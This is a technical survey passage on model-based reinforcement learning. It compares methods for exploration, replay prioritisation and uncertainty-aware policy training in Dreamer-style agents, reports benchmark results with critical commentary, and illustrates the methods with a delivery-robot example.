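Seyde and colleagues compared LOVE with a tuned Dreamer and with the same Dreamer plus a disagreement bonus. They used eight standard control tasks and four altered ones, in which they had set small rewards to zero. Averaging their task scores after 300,000 steps gives:

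| Agent | Altered tasks | Standard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LOVE | 654 | 624 |
| LOVE with β = 0 | 603 | 555 |
| Dreamer with disagreement bonus | 447 | 435 |
| Dreamer | 393 | 460 |

The bonus helped Dreamer on the altered tasks, where reward was rarer, and slightly hurt it on the others. LOVE did much better on both sets of tasks, which supports the argument that an agent with one task should explore where the return is uncertain. However, most of its lead remained when β was 0, so averaging five models seems to matter more than optimism. Optimism made the clearest difference on a cartpole task with sparse reward, where LOVE scored 631 with it and 192 without. Scores varied a lot between training runs.

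### The price of a model that works for every reward

In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) worked out how much extra data an agent needs if its model has to work for any task. They did this for worlds small enough to list every state. The agent first explores for some number of episodes without any reward. It then receives a reward function, which an adversary may have chosen, and must use only the recorded data to find a policy whose return is within ε of the best possible.

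With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the number of episodes grows as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| What the data has to support | Episodes |
|---|---|
| One reward, known in advance | $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$ |
| Any reward, revealed later | At least $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$ |

Learning a model that works for every reward therefore takes S times as much data as learning a policy for one reward. With 100 states, that is 100 times as many episodes.

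The extra factor comes from how much the agent has to learn about each action. To plan for one reward, it needs a good estimate of one number, the average value of the next state, but to plan for any reward it needs the probability of every possible next state, which can be up to S numbers.

Jin and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes close to this limit:

1. For each state and time step, set a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and train policies to collect it.
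2. Pick among all these policies at random to collect a dataset.
3. Estimate the probabilities of the next states from the dataset.
4. When a reward arrives, plan with these estimates.

For small ε, the algorithm needs about $S^2AH^5/\epsilon^2$ episodes. It can ignore states that every policy is very unlikely to reach, since they hardly affect the return. R-max, run without any reward, would also cover the environment, but Ridel and Cohen (2026) estimate in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* that it would need around $S^2AH^{11}/\epsilon^3$ episodes.

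These are worst-case results. Plan2Explore reached 81% of Dreamer's average with the same number of steps, even though an agent cannot visit every state separately in control tasks with camera images. Neural networks can apply what they learn in one state to similar ones, and in many environments an action can lead to only a few next states. Each step takes the delivery robot to a neighbouring position in its building, so the number of steps it needs should increase by far less than a factor of S.

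Ridel and Cohen proved a higher minimum of $S^2AH^3/\epsilon^2$ for environments whose dynamics can differ from one time step to the next. The best known algorithm matches this minimum. They also studied agents that explore without reward but know that the eventual reward will come from a limited list. For very small ε, the amount of exploration these agents need falls to about $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$, the same as for a single known reward.

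The extra factor of S therefore comes from preparing for every possible reward, and exploring without a reward does not by itself require it. If the building's managers can list the places where they might put the loading dock, the robot doesn't need a model that works for any task. The saving is guaranteed only at high accuracy, though. With 100 states and 20 steps per episode, Ridel and Cohen's algorithm achieves it in full only when ε is below about 0.0005.

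## Directing the model's training through replay

An exploration bonus improves the forward model by sending the agent to collect new experience. A designer can also apply curiosity to stored experience, by training the model more often on what is new or what it predicts badly. This takes no extra steps in the real environment. It could help the delivery robot's model with the 500 transitions from the entrance to the south corridor, because a uniformly sampled batch of 1,024 includes only about 0.5 such transitions on average.

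### A priority for every stored transition

Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, gave every transition in Dreamer's replay buffer a replay priority:

$$p_i = c\,\beta^{v_i} + (|\mathcal{L}_i| + \epsilon)^{\alpha}$$

The chance of drawing transition i is its priority divided by the sum of all priorities. Here $v_i$ counts how many times the agent has already trained on the transition, and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the world model's most recent loss on it. The settings are c = 10,000, β = 0.7, α = 0.7 and ε = 0.01.

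The count term, $c\beta^{v}$, gives higher priority to transitions that training has rarely used, and it shrinks by 30% with each use. The loss term raises the priority of transitions the model predicts badly. The exponent α narrows the gaps between large and small losses, and with α = 0 the losses would not affect priority. The small constant ε keeps the term above zero even for a perfect prediction. A new transition has no loss yet, so it enters the buffer with a fixed priority of 100,000.

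Suppose an ordinary loss is 10 and a large one is 1,000. The priorities are then:

| Transition | Count term | Loss term | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, never used | – | – | 100,000 |
| Used once, loss of 10 | 10,000 | 5.0 | 10,005 |
| Stale: v = 30, loss of 10 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Hard: v = 30, loss of 1,000 | 0.2 | 125.9 | 126.1 |

The fresh transition is about 19,000 times as likely to enter the next batch as the stale one. For the hard transition, the count term stays larger than the loss term until v reaches 13, so early draws depend mainly on novelty and later ones on difficulty. This balance depends on the scale of the losses. Kauvar and colleagues chose c with their model's average loss in mind, so another model may need a different value.

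Suppose the robot's buffer holds 1,000,000 old transitions, and the loss at the entrance to the south corridor is 100 times the loss elsewhere. Each of the 500 transitions there is then about 25 times as likely to enter a batch as an ordinary one, so a batch contains about 13 of them instead of 0.5. With α = 1, it would contain about 49. The real increase would be smaller because DreamerV3 trains on sequences of 64 steps, and Kauvar and colleagues choose each sequence by the priority of its last step, so every draw also includes the 63 steps before it.

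The method adapts *prioritised experience replay*, which researchers developed for model-free agents. That method usually ranks transitions by the critic's error instead of the world model's loss. It also includes a correction, which *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. If N is the number of stored transitions and P(i) the probability of drawing transition i, training multiplies the loss by

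$$\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}$$

raised to a power that grows to 1 over training. A transition that enters batches 25 times as often then counts for a twenty-fifth as much each time, so the average gradient is the same as under uniform sampling. Curious Replay's algorithm has no such correction. It changes what the model minimises, in the same way as multiplying the loss on the corridor's entrance by 25.

### A ball in an empty room

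Kauvar and colleagues tested whether uniform sampling slows an agent down by placing a Plan2Explore agent in an empty 3D arena with black walls. The agent had no task reward and explored by ensemble disagreement. After 500,000 steps, a magenta ball appeared near the centre. They counted how many steps the agent then took to touch the ball five times, with seven runs per method.

The agent took about 370,000 steps with uniform sampling and about 50,000 with Curious Replay. Ranking transitions by the critic's error helped only slightly. With only one term of the Curious Replay formula, the agent took 220,000 steps using the count term and 180,000 using the loss term, both fewer than with uniform sampling but far more than with the two terms together.

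The slow agent saw the ball as soon as it appeared, and for the first 50,000 steps both agents recorded similar amounts of data about it. But the slow agent's model failed to represent the ball in imagined rollouts. The exploring policy trains only in those rollouts, so it could not practise approaching the ball. Using curiosity to choose which stored data the model trains on can therefore change what an agent does, even though it adds no reward for any action.

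Two further checks suggest that Curious Replay helps because old records otherwise crowd out new ones. Emptying the buffer when the ball appeared, so that the model trained only on new data, also made the agent much faster, though the researchers tried this in only two runs. When the ball was there from the start, uniform sampling did as well as Curious Replay. Kauvar and colleagues tuned Curious Replay's settings on this same test, which may exaggerate its advantage, but every setting they tried beat uniform sampling.

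They found a similar effect with a task reward. In three control tasks, they restricted how far the simulated body could move and lifted the restriction after 500,000 steps. After another 250,000 steps, DreamerV2 had an average return of 508 with Curious Replay and 121 without it.

### Crafter and the standard control tasks

Crafter has no sudden change of this kind, but more of the game becomes available as the player progresses. An agent can't mine iron until it has made a stone pickaxe, so its first records of using a new tool are rare and important. The score is the geometric mean of the success rates across all achievements, and *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) notes that it rewards discovering new achievements more than repeating old ones. Human players score about 50%.

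In ten runs with Curious Replay, Kauvar and colleagues raised DreamerV3's score from a published 14.5% to 19.4%, the highest at the time. Ranking by the critic's error gave 17.0%. DreamerV3 took 244,000 steps to reach a 1% success rate at making a stone pickaxe with Curious Replay, and 745,000 without it. Shortly after the agent first found iron, records in which it held iron were used for training 6.2 times as often as they would have been under uniform sampling.

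More training on the same data did not make up for the lack of Curious Replay. When the researchers trained DreamerV2 eight times as often, its score rose from 12.0% to 15.7% with Curious Replay but fell from 11.7% to 11.0% without it.

These scores are from 2023. Researchers still use Crafter with the same budget of a million steps, as in *Dreamer-CDP*, and still find gains from changing what the model's training emphasizes. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorted experience into tiers and gave each tier its own weight in DreamerV3's world-model loss, which raised the mean score by 7.68% over three pairs of runs. Crafter is much easier with far more experience. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) trained a model-free PPO agent for 10 billion steps in a faster version of the game. The agent earned nearly every achievement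 in each episode and collected a diamond, one of the two hardest achievements, in 35.0% of episodes. This result isn't comparable to the million-step scores, because the agent had 10,000 times as many steps and received symbols instead of images. But it suggests that Crafter is hard at a million steps because of the shortage of data, which is the problem Curious Replay addresses.

On 20 standard control tasks, where nothing changes, Curious Replay made almost no difference to DreamerV3's average, but individual tasks moved a long way in both directions:

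| Task | Uniform sampling | Curious Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Quadruped, walk | 353 | 751 |
| Cheetah, run | 729 | 853 |
| Pendulum, swing up | 806 | 566 |
| Cartpole, swing up with sparse reward | 793 | 346 |
| Average of 20 tasks | 740 | 735 |

With three runs per task, some of this is noise. But DreamerV2 also did much worse on the sparse cartpole task, falling from 723 to 329, so that drop is probably real. Its average also fell, from 716 to 644.

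Other Dreamer-style agents have since adopted prioritised replay. Nguyen and Lee used both of Curious Replay's terms in their message-carrying agent, and *DreamerV3-XP* reports that ranking stored trajectories lowered the dynamics loss consistently.

### Records that stay hard to predict

A high loss can also come from randomness, as with the television in the lobby. Kauvar and colleagues argue that this is less of a problem when choosing what to replay than when choosing how to act, because a robot that replays its memories of the television can still go elsewhere. Balloch adds that the count term reduces the effect of noise.

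Kauvar and colleagues trained an agent to walk in front of a background that changed to a random image at every step. Over five runs, Curious Replay did as well as uniform sampling. But every record in this test had a random background, so the noise raised all the priorities by a similar amount. A buffer in which only some records are noisy is a harder case, because the noise can favour those records over the others.

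Suppose 5% of the robot's old records show the television, with a loss that stays at 1,000, and the other records have a loss of 10. About 57% of each batch the model trains on is then television static, even if the robot isn't watching the television. The count term doesn't prevent this, because it is close to zero for old records.

Noise can also distort what the model learns. Suppose a door opens on 90% of pushes, and the loss on a push is −ln of the probability the model gave the outcome. For a model with the correct probabilities, the loss is 0.11 when the door opens and 2.30 when it stays shut. The failures therefore have about eight times the priority of the successes, and make up nearly half the draws but only a tenth of the records. Training on these draws raises the predicted chance of failure until it settles at about 25% instead of 10%. In a real agent, the image loss would dilute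 this effect. The correction that Curious Replay leaves out would remove the bias, but also the extra emphasis on rare transitions.

High prediction error can be a poor guide to what a world model should train on. In *PROWL*, Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to find action sequences in Minecraft that a large video model predicted badly, then trained the model on those sequences. They penalized the policy for departing from a reference policy trained on recordings of human play. When the penalty was weak, the policy learned to swing the camera wildly. The model's error on these sequences stayed high, and training on them did little to improve its predictions elsewhere.

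The method worked better with a stronger penalty. On the hardest tenth of clips from three unfamiliar tasks, the model's error in predicting motion was 6.9% lower than when the data came from the reference policy. Both models used the same replay scheme, so the gain comes from the policy that searched for errors, not from how the buffer ranked them. However, Güzel and colleagues ran each setting only once.

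The buffer's ranking still differs usefully from Curious Replay's. Each sequence's score combines its current prediction errors with the change in error since the last scoring, so a sequence loses priority as the model learns to predict it. Schmidhuber proposed the reverse, rewarding improvement. Pure static keeps a high score under this ranking, so Güzel and colleagues rely on the penalty to keep such sequences out of the buffer. They also take half of each batch from ordinary recordings.

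### Priorities that go out of date

Kauvar and colleagues save computing time by recalculating a transition's priority only when the model trains on that transition, so the priority can become out of date. If it is too high, the transition is soon drawn into a batch, and training updates the priority. A priority that is too low can last much longer. If the model gradually gets worse at predicting an old part of the building, the transitions from there keep their low priorities until a rare draw reveals the error.

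Kauvar and colleagues saw no harm from this, but they suggest recalculating all the priorities occasionally. For a full DreamerV3 buffer of 5 million steps, that means running the model on about 4,900 batches without training on them. Güzel and colleagues rescore their buffer after every model update.

Low priorities for old records could also cause forgetting. To check, Kauvar and colleagues removed the magenta ball after a million steps and kept testing the model on recordings that showed it. Over six runs, the model's error did not rise with either kind of sampling. It rose sharply when they emptied the buffer at the moment they removed the ball. In another test, they changed the background of five control tasks and later changed it back. Agents with and without Curious Replay then scored about equally well on the original background.

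In these tests the agent could still sample its old transitions. Prioritized replay cannot recover a transition that the buffer has discarded, so an agent that moves through many tasks also needs a rule for what to keep.

### Keeping a sample of everything

*ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues, 2026) splits DreamerV3's replay buffer into two halves of 262,144 observations each. One half holds the most recent experience. The other holds a random sample of everything the agent has recorded, in chunks of 512 steps. Each new chunk gets a random number, and this half keeps the 512 chunks with the highest numbers. After n chunks, each one therefore has a 512/n chance of still being there, regardless of its age. For each batch, the agent picks one of the two halves at random and samples from it uniformly.

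The researchers trained agents on six Atari games in turn, for about 1.47 million frames each, without telling them when the game changed. They gave ordinary DreamerV3 the same total memory as ARROW, but in a single buffer of recent experience. If each frame is one observation, that buffer holds nothing from the previous game by about a third of the way into the next one. The long-term half of ARROW's memory ends up with roughly 85 chunks from each game. Half of all batches come from it, so each earlier game still gets about a twelfth of the training at the end.

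Alyahya and colleagues ran the games in both orders and repeated the experiment with six variants of CoinRun, a platform game. On their scale, 0 is random play and 1 is the score of an agent trained on that game alone. *Forgetting* is how far a score falls between the end of training on a game and the end of the whole sequence. *Forward transfer* compares scores during training on each game with those of the single-game agent, and is negative when the sequence slows learning. The table gives medians over five runs, with ARROW first and DreamerV3 second:

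| Tasks | Forgetting | Final average score | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 0.12 / 2.26 | 0.55 / −0.03 | −0.19 / 0.61 |
| Atari, reversed | 0.26 / 0.89 | 0.81 / 0.01 | −0.09 / −0.30 |
| CoinRun | 0.15 / 0.42 | 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.26 / 0.50 |
| CoinRun, reversed | −0.06 / 0.34 | 1.12 / 0.89 | 0.45 / 0.58 |

On Atari, DreamerV3 ended at about the level of random play, while ARROW kept much of what it had learned. DreamerV3's forgetting score can exceed 1 because it did better than the single-game agent on some games before losing the skill. The case for ARROW is weaker when the tasks are alike. On CoinRun in the original order, DreamerV3 forgot more than ARROW but still finished with a higher average score.

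ARROW usually learns new tasks more slowly, because half of its batches contain mostly old experience. When the researchers increased the long-term buffer's share of the memory from 25% to 50% to 75%, forgetting on Atari in the original order fell from 0.34 to 0.12 to 0.02, but forward transfer also fell, from −0.09 to −0.19 to −0.47. In other settings the pattern was less regular, and many of the differences were no larger than those between runs. On Atari, ARROW also needed a reward scale for each game, which the researchers worked out in advance. Each task's share of the long-term buffer also shrinks as the number of tasks grows.

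Unlike Curious Replay, this kind of buffer is meant to preserve old knowledge, and it gives no preference to anything the model has yet to learn. Alyahya and colleagues point out that the two could be combined by sampling from the recent half by priority, but they did not test this.

### Where the policy starts to practise

Dreamer's imagined rollouts start from the states in the world model's batch, so a replay priority meant for the model also determines where the policy's training rollouts start. In the television example, more than half of the robot's imagined rollouts would start in the lobby, and few would start on the route to the dock.

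This may be one reason why Curious Replay did badly on the sparse cartpole task, where an agent needs much practice in the few states that lead to reward. No experiment has tested that explanation. Kauvar and colleagues acknowledge that their signal may not match the task, and they suggest using different priorities for the model and the policy. On the ball test, they combined the model's loss and the critic's error in a single set of batches, but none of the proportions they tried matched Curious Replay.

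An uneven set of starting states isn't always harmful. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) creates one on purpose to help the policy learn. Its agent stores starting states together with rollout lengths and returns to the ones where the policy seems to have the most to learn, mixing in random ones. In Curious Replay, by contrast, the policy gets states chosen to suit the model.

### Different data for the model, the critic and the actor

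Balloch designed *dual-objective priority sampling* (DOPS) to train each part of Dreamer on data that suits it. In each batch for the world model, 80% of the samples are prioritised by Curious Replay and 20% are drawn uniformly. The uniform samples keep familiar experience in training, so that the critic stays accurate on ordinary states while the agent adapts to new ones.

The agent then generates a rollout from every state in the batch and measures how wrong the critic was along it. At each step, this error is

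$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

which is the gap between the critic's value for a state and a better-informed estimate made one step later. The critic trains on the rollouts with the largest errors, because it has the most to learn from them. The actor trains on the rollouts with the smallest errors, because it depends on the critic to judge its actions.

Suppose the building's managers move the loading dock. The critic still gives a high value to the corridor that led to the old location, so rollouts in that corridor have large errors. An actor trained on them would learn from outdated values. Balloch cites a proof that, under certain conditions, training the actor on transitions with large errors makes its gradient diverge from the true one. To keep these errors from changing the critic too sharply, he also uses a loss that grows in proportion to large errors rather than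 to their square. An error of 10 then changes the critic's weights no more than an error of 1 does.

The two sets of rollouts overlap. Each contains a fraction

$$k = \frac{1}{2 - W}$$

of the batch, where W is the share of each network's data that the other network also uses. With W = 0, each network gets half the batch and they share nothing. With W = 1, both get all of it. Balloch uses W = 0.5, so each gets 1/1.5, or two thirds. Two sets of two thirds have to share one third, which is half of each set. In a batch of 1,024 starting states, the actor trains on the 683 rollouts with the smallest errors and the critic on the 683 with the largest. About 341 in the middle train both.

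This division has a possible drawback. A large error can also mean that a rollout went better than the critic predicted, as when the robot picked up the parcel. Dreamer's actor normally learns the most from these rollouts. Under DOPS, a rollout in the top third trains only the critic, so the actor can't learn from it until the critic's error on it has fallen.

### Why the data cannot be fully separate

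Balloch rejects using separate batches for the model, the critic and the actor because each learns from what the others produce.

Neural networks are reliable only near the data they have trained on. If the actor practised from states that the model and the critic had not trained on, the model's predictions and the critic's values could both be wrong, and the actor would learn from those errors. The agent would then collect its next data in the real environment with a flawed policy. DOPS avoids this by starting every rollout from a state that the world model has just trained on, and by letting the critic and the actor share part of the data.

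Using a single batch also saves memory, because storing three independent priorities would take three times as much. DOPS draws from the buffer once and then only has to sort the rollouts in that batch.

### What DOPS achieved

Balloch compared DOPS with uniform sampling and Curious Replay, all in DreamerV3, on a simulated two-legged walker. The agent learned to walk, and then its thighs changed length, either from 0.175 to 0.3 metres or the reverse. The agent then had 100,000 steps to adapt. Balloch ran each method five times.

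DOPS was meant to improve adaptation, but its clearest lead over Curious Replay was in learning to walk from scratch, where Curious Replay needed about twice as many steps to reach the same reward. The two methods' final performance was similar. In adapting to shorter thighs, DOPS was about 1.5 times as fast as uniform sampling but no faster than Curious Replay, though DOPS's results varied less between runs.

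The dissertation also lists three other tests: a door that needs a different key, a maze whose safe walls turn into deadly lava, and a four-legged robot whose body changes density. The chapter on DOPS gives results only for the walker, and it doesn't test the 20% of uniform data and the split between critic and actor separately. The faster learning could therefore come entirely from a milder form of Curious Replay, not from giving the actor and the critic different data.

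## Limiting policy training where the model is unreliable

An exploration bonus rewards the policy for reaching states that the model predicts badly. Visiting those states in the real environment provides data to correct the model. But Dreamer's actor learns to reach them in imagined rollouts, where the predictions are still wrong, so it also learns from the model's errors.

### One estimate with two signs

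Suppose an unfamiliar door near the delivery robot's charging station leads to a cupboard, but the model predicts that it leads to the dock in 5 steps, for a return of 0.951. The north corridor has a value of 0.843. The ensemble disagreement along the imagined route through the door, discounted like reward, totals 0.3. With a weight of 0.5, adding the disagreement raises the route's value to 1.101, and subtracting it lowers the value to 0.801.

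The bonus leads the robot to open the door and record what is behind it, while the penalty leads it north, which is the right choice if it has to make a delivery now. The same estimate should therefore have a positive sign for collecting data and a negative one for training the task policy. A penalty alone gives the robot no reason to visit the south corridor and correct the model's prediction of a dead end.

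*COPlanner* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) uses model disagreement to choose actions both in the real environment and in the rollouts that train the policy. Before each step, the policy proposes several actions, and the agent simulates each one forward in the model. It picks the action with the highest total of predicted reward plus α times disagreement. The weight α is positive in the real environment, which favors actions where the model is uncertain, and negative in the rollouts, which discourages them. The policy trains only on task reward.

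With four candidate actions, four steps of lookahead, and α set to 1 and −0.5, this raised DreamerV3's performance by 9.6% on eight image-based control tasks and cut the number of real steps the agent needed by more than half. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tested the two parts separately, exploring optimistically helped more than training cautiously, and combining them worked best. The extra planning adds computing time.

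### A bonus and a filter in the same agent

Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, take a different approach. Their version of DreamerV3 adds disagreement to the reward, then discards the imagined rollouts where disagreement is unusually high. It works as follows:

1. The disagreement among five small predictors, as in Plan2Explore, is the uncertainty $u_t$.
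2. The actor and critic train on the reward $r_t + w\,u_t$, where w is a fixed weight.
3. For each step of the rollout, the agent keeps a running mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the uncertainty. Each update keeps 99.5% of the old value.
4. The agent flags a step if $u_t > \mu_t + \beta\sigma_t$, with β = 2.
5. If at least a quarter of a rollout's steps have flags, the agent discards the whole rollout.

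Suppose the robot imagines an eight-step rollout that enters the south corridor halfway through:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Standard deviation | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Threshold | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| This rollout | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.20 | **0.27** | **0.31** | 0.30 | 0.33 |

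Steps 5 and 6 exceed their thresholds and are flagged. That is exactly a quarter of the eight steps, so the agent discards the rollout. With only one flag, it would have kept all eight steps. The agent would discard a 15-step rollout if it had at least four flags.

Each step has its own threshold because uncertainty normally grows as a rollout gets longer. A single threshold for all eight steps would be about 0.29 in this example. It would allow an uncertainty of 0.25 at the first step, which is two and a half times the usual level there, but flag a fairly ordinary 0.30 at the last step. Separate thresholds gave better results in Liu and colleagues' tests.

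Because the thresholds are relative, the filter removes only the worst rollouts early in training, when the model is poor everywhere and the means are also high. The filter finds predictions that are unusually uncertain for this model, but other predictions may also be wrong.

When the filter discards the rollout into the south corridor, the actor also loses the bonus it would have earned there. It can still earn a bonus for going a little way in. Once the robot has recorded that stretch, the predictors agree on it, and the next rollouts can go further. The agent therefore explores outwards from what it knows, as long as it can reach new places in small stages.

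### Results in driving and other tasks

Liu and colleagues tested the agent mainly on highway driving in the CARLA simulator. These are averages over five runs after 100,000 training steps:

| Agent | Reward | Distance (m) | Crash intensity | Average braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus and filter | 476 | 502 | 3,064 | 0.42% |
| HarmonyDream | 413 | 426 | 3,128 | 0.87% |
| DreamerV3 | 375 | 391 | 2,449 | 1.29% |

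The new agent earned 27% more reward than DreamerV3, but its crash intensity was 25% higher. That increase doesn't support Liu and colleagues' description of its driving as more stable, which they base on its steering and braking less. If crash intensity adds up over an episode, the two agents have about the same crash intensity per metre driven, at 6.1 and 6.3, so the new agent would be driving further but no more safely.

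On six image-based control tasks, the agent averaged 608, against 457 for DreamerV3 and 542 for HarmonyDream. It also did best in four of five Atari games and in two sizes of 3D maze. Liu and colleagues chose the control tasks and Atari games because DreamerV3 was weak at them, so the gains on a full benchmark would probably be smaller.

In CARLA, the bonus and the filter each improved on DreamerV3 alone, and using both worked best. Five predictors did better than three, but seven or ten brought little further improvement.

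### Exploring where the policy can recover

Training one actor on both the task reward and the bonus gives the final policy a mixed goal. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with two actors that share a world model. Its agent, RECON, learns by imitation, using recordings of an expert and a discriminator network that scores how expert-like each step is, rather than a task reward.

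Chen and colleagues separate two questions: which of the model's predictions are safe to train on, and which unknown parts of the environment are worth visiting. The main actor's reward addresses the first, and the exploring actor's the second:

$$r^{\text{main}} = D - 10\,U \qquad\qquad r^{\text{explore}} = D + 10\,U\,G$$

Here D is the discriminator's score, U is ensemble disagreement, and G, the *recoverability*, is a number between 0 and 1. To calculate G, the agent takes the last state of the exploring actor's imagined rollout and lets the main actor continue from there for five steps. It compares the scores in the last three of these steps with δ, the main actor's usual score, and keeps the highest result:

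$$G = \max_{\text{last 3 steps}} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(D-\delta)/0.05}}$$

G is 0.73 if the main actor recovers to 0.05 above its usual score, and 0.12 if it stays 0.10 below. With a disagreement of 0.01, the exploring actor's bonus is 0.073 per step in the first case and 0.012 in the second.

Suppose the expert always took the north corridor. From the entrance to the south corridor, the robot can return to the expert's route within five steps, so exploring there earns a high reward. From deep in the basement it can't, so exploring there earns little reward, even though the model has learned nothing about the basement. But exploring the far end of the south corridor also earns little reward. RECON is designed to make the robot better at returning to the expert's route, not at finding a shorter one.

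In each 500-step episode, the exploring actor controls 15 stretches of 10 steps, and the main actor controls the other 350 steps. All the records go into one replay buffer. After training, only the main actor is used.

The closest comparison is CMIL, an earlier agent whose only actor has the same penalised reward and collects all the data. RECON did better than CMIL on six of eight tasks, equally well on one and worse on one. Its success rate in a simple maze was 100%, compared with 41% for CMIL, and it scored 594 on a running task, compared with 421. When Chen and colleagues delayed the agents' actions, RECON succeeded at closing a tap 85% of the time and CMIL 5%. The results come from three runs per task.

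Without the recoverability term, the exploring actor still helped early in training, but later results were worse, most clearly in the maze and on the running task. Some uncertainty is therefore not worth resolving for a given task, as Seyde and colleagues argued when they built LOVE. RECON's weak point is that it estimates recoverability inside the model, in places where the model is uncertain. In the maze, the estimates agreed well with real attempts to recover, but Chen and colleagues say the estimates still need to be more reliable far from the recorded data.

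### Penalties when no new data will come

The penalty in RECON comes from *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent has a fixed set of records and can't collect more. An online agent that is too optimistic about an unfamiliar place can go there and learn that it was wrong. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an offline agent can't check, so its optimism leads it to confidently choose actions that the records poorly support, and it then fails when deployed.

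Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train the policy in the model with the reward

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where u is an upper limit on the model's error for that state and action. The argument for this penalty has three steps:

1. The difference between a policy's return in the model and in reality is the sum, over the states it visits in the model, of how much each wrong prediction changes the value of the next state.
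2. No value can exceed the largest reward divided by 1 − γ, so each of these changes is at most u times that limit.
3. Subtracting the largest possible change at every step therefore gives a return that the policy is sure to reach in the real environment.

If the largest reward is 1 and γ = 0.99, the proof requires λ = 99, so an error of 0.01 would cancel almost the whole reward for a step. In practice, Yu and colleagues choose λ by hand and set u to the largest spread that any model in the ensemble predicts. This spread includes randomness in the environment, so penalizing it would keep the robot away from the television in the lobby, whereas a bonus for prediction error would keep the robot there.

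A policy trained with the penalty can still learn behavior that is absent from the recorded data. In one test, the data came from a simulated cheetah running, and the new task was to jump while running. The best recorded episode would have scored 1,809 on this task. A policy trained in the model scored 2,971 without the penalty and 4,017 with it.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard limit instead. If the agent can't be sure that the model is accurate for a state and action, the model predicts a move to an imaginary state called HALT, with a large negative reward at every step from then on. This is R-max with the sign of the imaginary reward reversed. Yu and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty, unlike HALT, lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

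Stronger penalties make imagined returns more accurate but also lower. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model Training* (2026), increasing λ for a four-legged robot reduced both the gap between imagined and simulated return and the imagined task reward.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether offline agents need a penalty at all. In their example, an agent chooses between two levers but has data only on the first, which pays out half the time. A large enough penalty makes the agent pull the first lever forever, even if the second is better. They instead train a policy with memory across 100 different models, so it learns to try the second lever briefly once deployed and then keep the better one.

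On four tasks where a simulated ant must navigate a maze with rare rewards, even a small penalty cut this agent's average score from 43.2 to 5.0. On 12 locomotion tasks, the same penalty made almost no difference, although a heavy one lowered the average from 80.1 to 57.4. But penalties nearly doubled the score on one hopping task, from 54 to 106, so the right amount depends on the data.

### What filtering can remove

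A filter for an online agent can have the same drawback. Suppose 10 of the robot's 1,024 imagined rollouts go all the way down the south corridor and reach the dock, and each has four flagged steps out of 15. Discarding them removes less than 1% of the training data but every example of the better route. The rollouts most likely to contain a rare reward are often long trips through unfamiliar states, where flags are also most likely.

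There is some evidence of this problem. When Wang and colleagues used cautious rollouts without optimistic exploration, one training run failed on the sparse-reward cartpole task, and the agent was slower to learn hopping at first. Eysenbach and colleagues' classifier penalty also discouraged exploration. Liu and colleagues' agent, which has both a bonus and a filter, scored slightly higher than DreamerV3 on the sparse-reward cartpole task (790 against 756). But they tested the filter by itself only in CARLA, where the agent earns reward all the time.

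Stopping a rollout at the first uncertain step keeps the reliable steps before it, but makes the agent depend more on the critic. Ni and colleagues stopped rollouts when uncertainty exceeded a limit set from the recorded data. The average locomotion score fell from 80.1 to 22.5 when they lowered the limit from the highest uncertainty in the data to the 90th percentile, because the shorter rollouts left the critic's overestimates uncorrected. Their agent had no penalty or new data to reduce those overestimates, so the effect on Dreamer would probably be smaller.

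Another option is to keep every rollout and give the uncertain steps less weight. Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues (2026), in *WIMLE*, multiply the critic's loss on each imagined step by

$$\frac{1}{\sigma + 1}$$

where σ is the spread of the ensemble's predictions. A step with σ = 0.25 gets a weight of 0.8, and one with σ = 4 gets 0.2. A rare reward still counts, but the critic learns from it more slowly. The agent solved 8 of 14 difficult humanoid tasks, against 5 for the best competitor. It also had a new kind of world model, so the weights may account for only part of the gain. Wang and colleagues object to weighting in general because the wrong predictions still take part in training.

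All these methods assume that high disagreement marks where the model is wrong. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu et al., 2026) points out that agreement between models doesn't show that experience supports a prediction. The robot's five predictors could all have learned that corridors with closed doors are dead ends, because they trained on the same records. They would then agree about the south corridor, and a filter based on disagreement would let the error through.

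Wen and colleagues instead train the forward model to output an amount of evidence, S, for each prediction. The doubt about a prediction is 2/(2 + S), which is 0.01 for S = 198 and 0.5 for S = 2. An extra loss pulls S towards zero wherever recorded transitions don't support it. The agent converts doubt into a *trust* between 0 and 1 and multiplies λ by it when calculating the λ-return. In the parcel example, the return from the first state was 1.77, and the critic's value for the next state was 1.50. With S = 2 at the first step, the return would fall to 1.63, closer to the critic's value.

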